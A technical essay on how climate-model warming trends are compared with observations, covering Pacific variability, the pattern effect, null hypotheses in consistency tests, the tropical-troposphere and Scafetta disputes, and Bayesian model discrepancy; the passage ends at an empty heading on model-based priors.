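Kosaka and Xie (2013), in *Recent global-warming hiatus tied to equatorial Pacific surface cooling*, put the real sequence of El Niños and La Niñas into a climate model by continually pushing its sea temperatures in the central and eastern tropical Pacific towards the observed anomalies. The region covers only 8.2% of the Earth's surface, and the model's atmosphere and ocean evolved freely everywhere else. They made ten runs with historical forcing and ten with forcing fixed at its 1990 level, and compared them with ten ordinary historical runs.

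In Kosaka and Xie's simulations of 1970 to 2012, the model's global temperature had a correlation of 0.97 with observations when the model was given observed Pacific temperatures, and 0.90 when it was not. Both correlations are high mainly because the model and the real world were both warming. After Kosaka and Xie removed the trend, the correlations fell to 0.70 and 0.26. This larger gap is much better evidence that the Pacific controls the timing of global temperature swings.

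In the runs with fixed forcing, global air temperature changed by 0.29 °C for each degree of change in the eastern tropical Pacific. By this estimate, Pacific cooling made the decade before 2013 about 0.15 °C cooler, relative to the 1990s, than it would otherwise have been. That is about three-quarters of a decade's warming at a rate of 0.2 °C per decade.

This method can capture effects that a regression can miss, such as changes in winds far from the Pacific, but only if the model simulates them correctly. Pushing the ocean temperature also adds or removes heat artificially. Most importantly, treating the result as a correction for natural variability assumes that the Pacific cooling was natural. Kosaka and Xie thought it probably was, partly because all the climate models projected that greenhouse gases would warm the tropical Pacific. That argument fails if the models share an error in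 that region.

### Filters trained on climate models

A large ensemble shows a model's forced response, so researchers can train a statistical method to estimate that response from a single run and then apply the method to observations. *Forced Component Estimation Statistical Method Intercomparison Project (ForceSMIP)* (Wills, Deser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of such methods, covering 30 that range from simple smoothing to neural networks. Participants could train their methods on large ensembles from five models. They then estimated the forced response from 1950 to 2022 in ten unlabelled datasets, nine from model runs and one from observations. The organisers scored the methods on five runs from models that the participants had not seen.

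Many of the methods worked well on the models, but methods that scored about equally gave a wide range of answers for the real world. Skill on models is therefore not enough to show which answer is right.

A filter trained on models can also make the real climate look more like them than it is. Gastineau and colleagues trained a neural network on four large ensembles and tested it on a fifth, holding out each of the five in turn. Its typical error for forced changes in local monthly air temperature was 0.1 to 0.4 °C. It underestimated the warming in the model with the highest transient sensitivity, presumably because the other four models warm less. If the real climate were more sensitive than the training models, the network could underestimate its forced warming too, and a test that relied on the network would not reveal that the models warm too little.

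As with the Pinatubo eruption in McKitrick's test, researchers who remove an influence from the observations should also remove it from each model run before comparing trends.

### Do models have too little slow variability?

In *Lacking oceanic-driven internal multidecadal climate variability is compensated by forced variability*, Hébert and Laepple (2025) argue that the oceans in many models vary too little over several decades. If so, a test that takes its estimate of natural variability from those models would be too strict.

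One study compared HadCRUT5 with nine CMIP6 models, using 30 runs of each. After removing the part of local temperature change that follows carbon dioxide forcing, it mapped where swings lasting 30 to 80 years were clearly correlated with the global average. These places covered 50% of the ocean and 31% of the land in the observations, compared with 64% and 69% in the models.

Ocean processes should produce their largest temperature swings at sea, whereas forcing from aerosols and volcanoes should affect land more, because land warms and cools faster. Hébert and Laepple conclude that the real swings came mostly from the ocean, and that in many models, too much forced variability makes up for weak ocean variability. Natural archives of past climate also suggest that models underestimate regional swings lasting longer than a decade.

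However, Hébert and Laepple cite research in which models reproduce the variability of the global average well. Much of that variability is forced, so this agreement does not show that the models produce enough internal variability. Mann (2022) cites several studies that attribute the slow swings in the Atlantic to forcing, and an analysis that found no consistent sign of such an oscillation in CMIP5 control runs. If those studies are right, the models are not missing much internal variability. But the control runs are weak evidence for this, because they would also show no oscillation if the models wrongly lacked one.

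The case that models simulate too little natural variability is stronger for individual oceans than for the global average. A reasonable precaution is to repeat a test with the spread from the models' internal variability increased by, say, half. If a mismatch then disappears, it is not good evidence against the models.

### The pattern effect

Variability can also change how strongly the planet responds to forcing. In the heat budget $N = F - \lambda T$, the factor $\lambda$ depends on where the warming occurs. Warming in the western tropical Pacific heats the air high above much of the tropics. This helps low clouds form over the cooler eastern Pacific, where they reflect sunlight. Warming in the eastern Pacific tends to break up those clouds and let in more sunlight. For the same average warming, the planet therefore loses more heat to space if the warming is concentrated in the west.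 Climate scientists call this the pattern effect.

Since about 1980, the western Pacific has warmed strongly while parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have cooled. In *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*, Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024) ran the atmospheric parts of eight climate models with observed sea-surface temperatures. They calculated the effective climate sensitivity, the value ECS would have if $\lambda$ stayed as it was from 1981 to 2014. The average was 2.1 °C, lower than when the same models calculated their own ocean temperatures.

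To see the effect on a trend, take the earlier example of a model with an ECS of 3 °C and a TCR of 1.8 °C. Its $\lambda$ is 1.23 and its ocean uptake factor $\kappa$ is about 0.83. If forcing grows by 0.41 watts per square metre per decade, the model warms by

$$\frac{0.41}{1.23 + 0.83} = 0.20 \text{ °C per decade}$$

An effective sensitivity of 2.1 °C raises $\lambda$ to 1.76 and lowers the trend to 0.16. Armour and colleagues estimated that with the observed pattern of ocean warming, the eight models would on average have warmed 0.05 to 0.09 °C per decade more slowly, depending on the method. The reduction was larger in the more sensitive models. Some models may therefore have warmed too fast since 1981 because their oceans warmed in the wrong places, even if their long-term sensitivity is right.

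*Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) gives reason for more scepticism. In a control run of one model, changes in $\lambda$ between 30-year periods could have been largely statistical noise, and the trend in any single region did not determine them. According to the paper, there could still be a real effect if the observed pattern is exceptional and acts in several regions at once. The observed pattern may well meet both conditions, since the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean both cooled and models very rarely reproduce the Pacific trend.

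### Chance or model error in the Pacific

Most models show the eastern equatorial Pacific warming faster than the west, the opposite of what happened. Simpson and colleagues compared the difference between the western and eastern trends from 1979 to 2023 in 495 model runs with observations. Only one run matched the central observed estimate, and only 20 exceeded the lowest estimate.

The mismatch could still be due to chance. The observed pattern resembles an extreme phase of a slow natural swing called the Interdecadal Pacific Oscillation, and Armour and colleagues cite evidence that such swings are larger in reality than in models. If so, the observed trend was less unusual than one in 495. Simpson and colleagues also warn that researchers who test many regions and variables will find some large mismatches by luck. But the Pacific mismatch has persisted for over four decades and does not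 depend on the exact start and end dates, so luck alone is a less convincing explanation.

Several errors in the models could also explain the mismatch. Their average Pacific temperatures are biased, which may distort the response to greenhouse gases. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *When Neptune nudges dominoes* describes the hypothesis that the problem starts in the Southern Ocean, where the models also fail to reproduce the observed cooling. In support of this, Armour and colleagues report that adding Antarctic meltwater to one model cooled the Southern Ocean, brought the Pacific pattern closer to observations and slowed global warming. Standard historical runs leave out this meltwater. A finer grid also reduced the mismatch in one model, for reasons that are still unclear. Simpson and colleagues think a full explanation probably needs several causes.

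Filtering the record cannot settle whether the eastern Pacific cooling comes from internal variability or from a forced response that the models lack. *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* (2026) uses a filter that attributes the cooling to internal variability, but explains that the filter would also attribute such a forced response to internal variability.

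The Pacific trend also does not explain every difference in global warming. Across the models, runs with less warming in the eastern Pacific also have less global warming, but the real world warmed faster than this relationship predicts from the observed Pacific trend. Models that matched that trend might therefore warm too slowly overall. Removing the effect of the Pacific cooling gives a fairer test of the models' forced response if the cooling was due to chance, but hides one of the models' errors if it was forced.

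## Testing whether the observed trend fits the model range

A consistency test checks whether the gap between the observed and modelled trends is larger than chance alone could produce. To calculate how large a gap chance could produce, researchers must assume what they would see if nothing were wrong with the models. They have used two assumptions, and models can fail the test under one and pass under the other with the same data. Much of the argument over whether models agree with observations comes from confusing the two assumptions.

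### The two null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is the assumption that a test tries to reject. One candidate is that the models are right on average. Each model's trend $b_i$ is then the real forced trend $\beta$ plus an error, and the errors cancel over many models:

$$b_i = \beta + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \mu = \beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the average trend over all models that scientists might have built in the same way. If this hypothesis is true, averaging more models brings the average trend closer to the true trend.

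The other candidate is that the real world is one more draw from the same distribution as the models:

$$b_o,\ b_1,\ \dots,\ b_M \sim D$$

where $b_o$ is the observed trend, $M$ is the number of models and $D$ is the distribution they all share. Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, call these two readings of an ensemble "truth-centred" and "statistically indistinguishable".

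If the real world is like one more model, the observed trend will typically differ from the model average by about one standard deviation of the models' trends, however many models there are. In the same way, measuring more pupils gives a better estimate of a school's average height but doesn't bring the next pupil's height closer to that average.

The models are unlikely to be exactly right on average, because they share code and assumptions, and therefore errors. In CMIP3, averaging more models did not make the result converge on the observations. The average is still worth testing because many graphs and planning documents use it.

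### One data set, three answers

Suppose 20 models, with one run each, have trends that average 0.25 °C per decade, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The observed trend is 0.17, with a standard error of 0.03 that comes mostly from natural variability. The gap is 0.08 °C per decade. The table shows three tests that divide this gap by different numbers. A result above about 2 is significant at the 5% level.

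| Test | Divide the gap by | Result with 20 models | Result with 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only | $0.05/\sqrt{M}$ | 7.2 | 16 |
| Two-error | $\sqrt{0.05^2/M + 0.03^2}$ | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Spread | $0.05$ | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The mean-only result of 7.2 shows only that 0.17 is not the average trend of this kind of model. It is not evidence of a model error, because the calculation ignores any effect of El Niño or La Niña on the observed trend, so even a perfect model could fail. In the last column, adding models with the same average and spread more than doubles the result, although the mismatch is no larger.

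The two-error test also accounts for the uncertainty in the observed trend. Its result of 2.5 is good evidence that the models' average warming trend is higher than the real forced trend. The best estimate of the excess is 0.08 °C per decade, with a 95% range of about 0.02 to 0.14. The result doesn't show whether the excess comes from the models' sensitivity or from the forcing used to drive them, or that any particular model is wrong.

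The spread test gives a value of 1.6. If the observed trend were another draw from the distribution of model trends, a trend at least this far from the model average would occur about 11% of the time. That is not unusual enough to reject the hypothesis that the observed trend comes from this distribution. The observed trend is therefore consistent with the model range, but this does not show that the model average is accurate.

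The last two results are consistent. These models warm too fast as a group, but some of them warm at about the observed rate.

The 0.05 comes from single runs, so it already includes natural variability. If each of the 20 trends were instead the average of a large ensemble, the variability would have to be added back, making the denominator $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.03^2} = 0.058$ and lowering the result to 1.4.

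### The dispute over the tropical atmosphere

The best-known disagreement between these tests concerned the tropical troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rather than the Earth's surface. In models, this layer warms faster than the surface, but some satellite and weather balloon records showed it warming more slowly or hardly at all. In a paper published online in December 2007, David Douglass, John Christy, Benjamin Pearson and Fred Singer applied the mean-only test and concluded that models and observations disagreed significantly. Singer went further and claimed that the results falsified human-caused greenhouse warming.

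*Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere* (Santer, Thorne and colleagues, 2008) repeated the comparison for 1979 to 1999 with 49 runs of 19 models. In the lower troposphere, the models warmed by an average of 0.215 °C per decade. The observed trend was 0.166 °C per decade in the Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) satellite record but only 0.060 °C in the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) satellite record.

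Because El Niño has a very strong effect on the tropical atmosphere, the 252 months of UAH data counted as only about 15 independent ones after the correction for correlated months. This made the standard error of the trend 0.138 °C per decade, more than twice the trend itself. When Santer and colleagues included this uncertainty, the test statistic fell from 7.16 to 1.11 for UAH and from 2.25 to 0.37 for RSS, and neither result remained significant.

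They also showed how far chance can move such a trend. Five runs of one Japanese model, with identical physics and forcing, had trends ranging from 0.04 to 0.37 °C per decade. Another of their tests compared the observations with each run separately:

$$d = \frac{b_m - b_o}{\sqrt{s_m^2 + s_o^2}}$$

where $s_m$ and $s_o$ are the standard errors of the two trends. At the 5% level, none of the 49 runs differed significantly from RSS and only one differed from UAH. This is a lenient test, because the large errors in both trends can hide a real difference.

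The strongest evidence against the mean-only test came from artificial data. Santer and colleagues generated many series from a single random process, treated one as the observations and the rest as models, and tested for a difference. Because every series came from the same process, a test at the 5% level should have falsely found a difference about 5% of the time. The mean-only test found one 65% of the time with 19 series and 84% of the time with 100, while the two-error test stayed within one or two percentage points of 5%.

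The mean-only test raises false alarms because it divides the gap between the observations and the model average by too small a standard deviation. If the observations are one more draw from the same distribution as the models, the gap has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{1+1/M}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across the $M$ models. The test divides by $s/\sqrt{M}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{M+1}$. With 99 models that factor is 10, so an ordinary gap of one standard deviation looks like ten.

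Santer and colleagues were therefore right about the test, but their conclusion that no serious discrepancy remained was less secure. They also subtracted the tropospheric temperature from the surface temperature, which removes much of their shared variability and makes a mismatch easier to detect. The models passed the two-error test for all four surface records with RSS data, but failed it for all four with UAH data. The data also ended in 1999, because most of the model runs did.

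In *The Consistency of Modeled and Observed Temperature Trends in the Tropical Troposphere* (2009), McIntyre and McKitrick applied the same two-error test to observations up to June 2009, assuming that the model trends had continued. The result for UAH rose from 1.11 to 2.42, which is significant, while the result for RSS rose only to 1.08. When they compared the troposphere with the HadCRUT3 surface record, the mismatch became significant even with RSS. An earlier comment on the same dispute, *An updated comparison of model ensemble and observed temperature trends* (2009), agreed that the observed trend must be treated as uncertain, so they were not repeating Douglass's mistake. According to Climate Audit's *McKitrick et al (2010) accepted by Atmos Sci Lett* (2010), the journal that had published Santer's paper rejected their comments twice.

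*Panel and multivariate methods for tests of trend equivalence in climate data* (McKitrick, McIntyre and Herman, 2010) uses methods from econometrics, including a panel regression, which fits all the model and observed series together and includes a term for the difference between modelled and observed trends. If the trends are equal, that term should be close to zero. For 1979 to 2009, the model trends were about twice the observed trend in the lower troposphere and four times the observed trend in the middle troposphere, and both differences were significant at the 1% level.

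The error ranges for the models were much narrower than Santer's, which made some readers suspicious. The null hypothesis partly explains the narrower ranges. *Supplementary Information for McKitrick, McIntyre and Herman* (2010) explains that if every series has the same trend, each one provides information about that trend, so the analysis can pool them. McKitrick defended this choice in Climate Audit's *Ross on Panel Regressions* (2010), arguing that a test that starts by assuming the models disagree with each other cannot show that they agree with the observations. A commenter replied that no model is exactly right, so a test of exact equality will always fail if it includes enough models.

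McKitrick's method is suitable for testing whether the models are right on average, and in the tropical troposphere they were not. It can't show that the observed trend lies outside the model range, which is a separate hypothesis. Later evidence has largely supported his finding of a mismatch. Simpson and colleagues report that the tropical troposphere has warmed in both models and observations, but too much in most model runs. A recent revision of the satellite record with the most warming widened the gap. Simpson and colleagues think the likely causes include natural variability, the pattern of ocean warming, forcing errors, observational errors and too high a sensitivity in some models. None of this applies directly to the surface, where the models match the long-term warming better.

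### Short trends in global temperature

In *Assessing the consistency between short-term global temperature trends in observations*, Michaels, Knappenberger and colleagues (2013) applied the spread test to global temperature observations up to December 2009. The team included well-known critics of climate models, among them Patrick Michaels and John Christy, as well as the climate scientist James Annan, who had argued for treating the real world as one more draw from the ensemble.

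They tested observed trends of every length from 5 to 15 years against 51 runs of 20 CMIP3 models. For each length, they calculated the model trends in every possible window between 2001 and 2020, moving the window one month at a time. Pooling these windows was reasonable because the average model trend hardly changes over those two decades. This method produced 3,060 trends of 15 years, though most overlap and so are far from independent. They stopped at 15 years because longer observed trends would include the effects of the Pinatubo eruption, which was not in the model scenario. They gave each model equal weight and widened the distribution of trends slightly to allow for measurement error.

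Most of the observed trends fell between the 5th and 20th percentiles of the model trends. In HadCRUT and the two satellite records, the trends over 8, 12 and 13 years were below the 5th percentile. In the models, the probability of no warming (a trend of zero or less) was 6 to 8% over 10 years, depending on the method, and about 5% over 11 years.

Annan interpreted the results cautiously on his blog, julesandjames. The lowest surface trends were only just below the 5th percentile, which corresponds to the 10% level if the test also allows for trends that are too high. The 11 trend lengths all include the same final five years, so finding them all near the edge is not 11 separate pieces of evidence. But he also warned against complacency, because wrong models would produce this kind of result in the years before the evidence became conclusive.

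Michaels and colleagues concluded that much of the mismatch lay in the models. They argued that carbon dioxide emissions had followed the scenario and that every temperature record gave a low trend, so neither the emissions nor the records could be the main cause. They dismissed these explanations too quickly. Carbon dioxide is only part of the forcing, as the later corrections for sunlight and volcanic particles showed. Arctic coverage probably mattered too, since NASA's record, which covers more of the region than HadCRUT did at the time, was generally the closest to the models. When a commenter suggested masking the model output to match the observations, Annan agreed that coverage could matter but said masking would take a lot of work. Finally, the 12-year trend began in January 1998, during a very strong El Niño.

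### Rank histograms and reliable ensembles

The spread test treats the range of the models as a range of probabilities. Van Oldenborgh and Doblas-Reyes (2011), in *An estimate of the reliability of climate model trends*, point out that this is valid only if the ensemble is reliable. In a reliable ensemble, events that the models give a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Researchers need many comparisons to test this, because a single observed trend is not enough.

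One tool is the rank histogram. For each year, researchers sort the model runs from coldest to warmest and record the observation's rank. With 9 runs there are 10 possible ranks. If the real world is one more draw from the same distribution as the runs, every rank is equally likely, and over 150 years each should come up about 15 times. julesandjames' *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010) describes a flat histogram as the standard test of reliability.

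Different departures from a flat histogram indicate different errors. If too many observations fall at both ends, the ensemble is too narrow. If they cluster in the middle, it is too wide, and if they cluster among the cold ranks, the models are too warm. Hawkins and Sutton used a coarse version of this method when they counted the years outside given percentiles, and they found that the result depends strongly on the baseline. Neighbouring years are also correlated, so an uneven histogram is weaker evidence than it would be if the years were independent.

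Annan and Hargreaves (2010), in *Reliability of the CMIP3 ensemble*, used this approach to compare the models with observations of the present-day climate. Hargreaves (2011) describes the ensemble as "reasonably" reliable, at least on the global scale, meaning that the test did not reject the hypothesis that the real world was indistinguishable from the models. She adds that this doesn't settle whether the models' forecasts are reliable. Tuning also made the comparison easier to pass than a test of projected warming would be.

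A large ensemble from one model makes the histogram more informative, because the runs differ only in their natural variability. If the model's variability is too small, observations will fall outside the range on both sides. If its forced warming is too strong, they will drift towards the cold end of the range as the warming builds up. Suarez-Gutierrez, Milinski and Maher used this difference in *Exploiting large ensembles for a better yet simpler climate model evaluation* (2021) to separate the two kinds of error in ten models without first estimating the forced response in the observations.

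The largest disagreements with observations came from models whose forced warming was too strong in recent decades. Suarez-Gutierrez and colleagues found no systematic error in the size of the models' natural variability in global temperature. But all ten models misrepresented variability over the Southern Ocean and overestimated it over land areas such as the Amazon and South Asia. The large ensemble of the Max Planck Institute's model matched observations best overall, followed by two American models.

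These results make it less likely that model ranges for global temperature are generally too narrow, but they are weaker evidence about swings that last several decades. Too much variability in a model can also hide forced warming that is too strong, because the wider range may still include the observations.

### A wide ensemble passes easily

The spread test is easier to pass when the models disagree more. Suppose we add ten absurd models to the 20 in the earlier example, five that warm by 0.05 °C per decade and five that warm by 0.45. The average stays at 0.25, but the standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.12 and the test result falls from 1.6 to 0.6. The ensemble appears to agree better with the observations, even though every added model is further from the observations than the average is. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studies climate policy, made the same point in a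 comment at Climate Audit by adding 55 nonsense forecasts to the IPCC's.

This is a good reason to report the width of the range along with the result, and to test models one at a time where there are enough runs. But even if every model were perfect, about one in 20 would fail its test at the 5% level by chance.

### Low power

The spread test can have low power, meaning that it would probably miss a real error. In the example, the models' standard deviation of 0.05 could combine 0.03 from natural variability and 0.04 from real differences between models, because $0.03^2 + 0.04^2 = 0.05^2$. Suppose the real forced trend is 0.17 °C per decade, so the models' average trend of 0.25 is too high by 0.08. The models fail the spread test only if the observed trend is below 0.25 − 1.96 × 0.05 = 0.152. Natural variability would push it that low only about 27% of the time, so the test would usually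 miss the error. The two-error test would detect it about 72% of the time.

A longer record reduces the 0.03 from natural variability but not the 0.04 from model differences. Even with no variability, the spread test would give only 0.08 / 0.04 = 2.0. An ensemble whose members disagree this much can therefore hardly fail the test, however long the record is.

The number of runs also limits the test. If researchers use only ranks, without assuming a bell-shaped distribution, the most extreme result possible is an observed trend above or below all the runs. With 20 runs, the chance of that is 1 in 21 on each side, or 9.5% for both sides together. A two-sided test therefore can't reject an ensemble of 20 at the 5% level. The ensemble would need at least 39 runs for rejection to be possible.

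### Start dates chosen after seeing the data

The 5% level is correct only if researchers choose the period before looking at the temperatures. If they can pick the most extreme of $k$ independent periods, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which is 23% for five periods and 40% for ten. Periods with different start dates usually overlap, so they provide fewer independent chances than the number of possible start years suggests, but the false alarm rate can still be far above 5%. The years from 1998 to 2012, which John Fyfe and colleagues tested in 2013, attracted attention because the warming looked slow.

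In *Global temperature evolution* (2017), Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Niamh Cahill found that the data up to 2016 were consistent with a steady warming trend since the 1970s plus random short-term variability. They attributed claims of a significant slowdown to statistical mistakes, such as failing to account for how the start date was chosen. They tested for a change in the rate of warming rather than for agreement with models, but choosing the period after seeing the data biases both kinds of test in the same way.

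Fitting a separate trend line to the chosen years can cause a further error. If that line begins in a hot year such as 1998, it may start well above where the line for the earlier years ends. The two lines then imply a sudden jump in temperature, which includes some of the warming that seems to be missing from the later trend.

A start date is safer if it is chosen for a reason unrelated to the temperatures, such as the beginning of satellite measurements in 1979 or the first year of a projection. Researchers can also show the trend for every start date. Selection also affects the literature as a whole. Simpson and colleagues suggest that a discrepancy is probably easier to publish than a success.

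### Leaving out natural variability: the Scafetta exchange

The error in Douglass's test reappeared in a dispute over CMIP6. In 2022, Nicola Scafetta grouped 38 models by their ECS and compared their warming from 1980–1990 to 2011–2021 with the warming in ERA5 and other records. He concluded that the models with an ECS above 3 °C had warmed too much.

Gavin Schmidt, Gareth Jones and John Kennedy objected in a 2023 comment that Scafetta had treated the observed warming as almost exact. His error range left out natural variability, and they argued that he should have used the spread of each model's runs as well as its average. Scafetta replied that natural variability is not a measurement error. El Niños and La Niñas really happened, so in his view they do not make the average temperature of a decade less certain.

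For a rough calculation, suppose yearly temperatures vary by 0.1 °C around the trend and neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.5. Variability then gives an 11-year average a standard error of about 0.05 °C, and the difference between two such averages a standard error of about 0.07 °C. At 0.2 °C per decade, the forced warming between the two periods is 0.62 °C. The table compares an observed warming of that size with two models whose forced warming is known from many runs.

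| Model's forced warming | Gap | Result with measurement error only (0.02 °C) | Result with variability added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 °C | 0.13 °C | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 °C | 0.28 °C | 14 | 3.7 |

Scafetta is right that thermometers measured the actual warming to within a few hundredths of a degree. But climate models aren't meant to reproduce the timing of real El Niños, so the test has to allow for variability, whether researchers add it to the observations or to the model. Schmidt, Jones and Kennedy therefore had the better argument about the method. With their correction, moderately fast models like the one in the first row fit the record, but a model that warms as fast as the one in the second row still doesn't. The most sensitive models may therefore be inconsistent with the observations.

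### A checklist

Simpson and colleagues recommend many of these steps for comparing trends:

1. Before calculating anything, write down the period, the main temperature record and the null hypothesis.
2. Prepare the model output in the same way as the record, and check whether the real forcing matched the scenario.
3. Compare the observed trend with individual runs, giving each model equal weight. Test the model average separately, and include the uncertainty in the observed trend.
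4. Check that the models' natural variability is about the right size, then repeat the test with a larger value.
5. Repeat it with other temperature records and other start and end dates. If the result changes, treat the matter as undecided.
6. Report the width of the model range and the smallest error that the test would probably have detected.

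## Bayesian tests, priors and allowance for model error

Unlike consistency tests, Bayesian methods can measure how much more credible one surviving model is than another and take account of other evidence about the climate. They also let researchers state how wrong they expect the models to be. However, the results can depend heavily on assumptions that researchers cannot check against the temperature record.

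### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the data. For two models A and B,

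$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{data})}{P(A \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid B)}{P(\text{data} \mid A)}$$

Suppose the observed trend is 0.18 °C per decade, with a standard error of 0.03 that includes natural variability. Model A has a forced trend of 0.26 and model B has one of 0.20. If the errors follow a bell-shaped distribution, the likelihood of each model is proportional to

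$$\exp\left(-\frac{\text{gap}^2}{2 \times 0.03^2}\right)$$

This is 0.029 for model A, which misses by 0.08, and 0.80 for model B, which misses by 0.02. The data therefore favour B by 28 to 1. If the two models were equally credible beforehand, B now has a probability of 97%.

The ratio compares the models only with each other, so it could favor B even if B fit the observations poorly. To test a model on its own, researchers use a predictive check, in which they simulate the observations they would expect if the model were right and see whether the real observations would be unusual among them. An error at least as large as B's 0.02 would occur about half the time if B were right, but one at least as large as A's 0.08 would occur less than 1% of the time if A were right. If A's only rival were a model with a trend of 0.35, the ratio would favor A by about 270,000 to 1, but A would still fail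 the check.

### A term for the model's own error

The calculation so far assumes that one of the two models is exactly right, which nobody believes of a climate model. In 2001, the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to allow for the inadequacy that remains even when a model uses its best-fitting parameter values. One of their test cases was a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. Applied to temperature trends, the idea is to write

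$$z = m(\theta) + \delta + v + e$$

where $z$ is the observed trend, $m(\theta)$ is the model's trend with parameter values $\theta$, $v$ is natural variability and $e$ is measurement error. The new term $\delta$ is the model discrepancy, the difference between the model's best possible output and the real climate. It could include the effects of badly represented clouds or of Antarctic meltwater that the model leaves out. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, explains that $\delta$ has no "true" value, because it is a simple stand-in for a very complicated difference.

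If researchers don't know whether a model is too warm or too cool, they can give its error $\delta$ a mean of zero and a standard deviation $\sigma_\delta$. With $\sigma_\delta = 0.05$, the total standard deviation rises from 0.03 to $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.058$, and the data favour B by only 2.4 to 1. Model A now passes the predictive check, because a miss of 0.08 or more would occur about 17% of the time.

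| Standard deviation of the discrepancy, °C per decade | Odds for B from the data | Probability of B, equal priors | Probability of B, prior 3 to 1 for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 to 1 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 2.4 to 1 | 71% | 45% |
| 0.10 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% | 31% |

The last column shows the result for someone who thought A three times as credible as B before seeing the trend, perhaps because A simulates clouds better. The temperature record outweighs this prior if the discrepancy is small, but the prior determines the result once the discrepancy's standard deviation reaches 0.05.

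An error that both models share can reverse their ranking, so the average of $\delta$ matters as well as its size. Armour and colleagues estimated that the observed pattern of ocean warming would have slowed the warming in their models by 0.05 to 0.09 °C per decade. If both models get this pattern wrong, so that $\delta$ is −0.07 for each, their corrected trends are 0.19 and 0.13. With an error of 0.03, the data then favour A by about 4 to 1.

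### Why the record cannot set this term

The discrepancy is hard to estimate from the temperature record because any mismatch has more than one explanation. For example, an observed trend of 0.18 fits model A with a discrepancy of −0.08 exactly as well as model B with a discrepancy of −0.02.

Choosing the $\sigma_\delta$ that makes each model fit best doesn't solve the problem. It would give model A, the worse model, an allowance of 0.074 and model B an allowance of zero. The odds for B would then fall from 28 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1, without any new evidence about either model.

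Having more data doesn't necessarily help. In a talk on his work with Brynjarsdóttir, O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, used the example of a machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The model assumes that work is proportional to effort, $y = \beta x$, and the true efficiency $\beta$ is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is

$$y = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

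Fitting the straight line to measurements with $x$ between 0.1 and 4, without a discrepancy term, gives these estimates of $\beta$:

| Number of measurements | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

With 91 measurements, the true value is more than six standard deviations away. More data only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

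O'Hagan then added a flexible discrepancy term. The range for $\beta$ became much wider and stopped getting worse with more data, but it still missed the true value. Predictions within the range of the measurements improved as data accumulated, but predictions at $x = 6$, beyond the data, did not. For any value of $\beta$ there is a discrepancy that makes the model match reality perfectly, so even unlimited data could not separate $\beta$ from the discrepancy.

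The efficiency $\beta$ corresponds to climate sensitivity, and the untested range beyond $x = 4$ to the climate of 2100. A flexible correction could make a climate model match the past century closely without improving its projection. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the prior on the discrepancy can keep influencing the estimated parameters however much data researchers collect.

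The remedy is better prior information about the error. For the machine, O'Hagan suggested requiring the discrepancy to be zero when there is no effort and increasingly negative as effort rises, because friction always reduces output. Climate researchers can sometimes reason the same way, such as when they know that a missing process would have slowed the warming, but more often they have to rely on expert judgement. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) says that climate modellers usually tune their models by widening the tolerances or seeking a compromise between conflicting observations. It also notes that a model's structural error is hard to distinguish from a bias in the observations.

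A reasonable rule is to report the result for several sizes of discrepancy, as in the table of odds above. A conclusion is weak if it holds only when the models are assumed to have almost no error.

### How priors on sensitivity move the answer

The same calculation works for a continuous quantity such as TCR. If forcing grows by 0.41 watts per square metre per decade, the observed trend implies a TCR of 1.62 °C with a standard deviation of 0.27 °C. Allowing for a discrepancy of 0.05 °C per decade raises the standard deviation to 0.53 °C.

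To combine this estimate with a prior, we weight each by the inverse of its variance:

$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{\mu_0/\sigma_0^2 + \mu_d/\sigma_d^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\sigma_d^2}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are those of the estimate from the data.

| Prior for TCR | Posterior, no discrepancy | Posterior, with discrepancy |
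|---|---|---|
| 1.8 ± 0.4 °C | 1.7 ± 0.2 °C | 1.7 ± 0.3 °C |
| 2.4 ± 0.4 °C | 1.9 ± 0.2 °C | 2.1 ± 0.3 °C |

The first prior roughly matches the IPCC's likely range, and the second suits someone who finds the most sensitive models convincing. The observed record brings the estimates from the two priors to within 0.2 °C of each other if the analysis makes no allowance for model error, but they still differ by about 0.4 °C when it includes one.

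The IPCC's range is also not a fully independent prior, because the panel used past warming as one of its lines of evidence. Combining that range with the temperature record counts some of the same data twice and makes the answer look too precise. A prior built from studies of clouds or ancient climates avoids most of this problem.

### Using the models to set the prior

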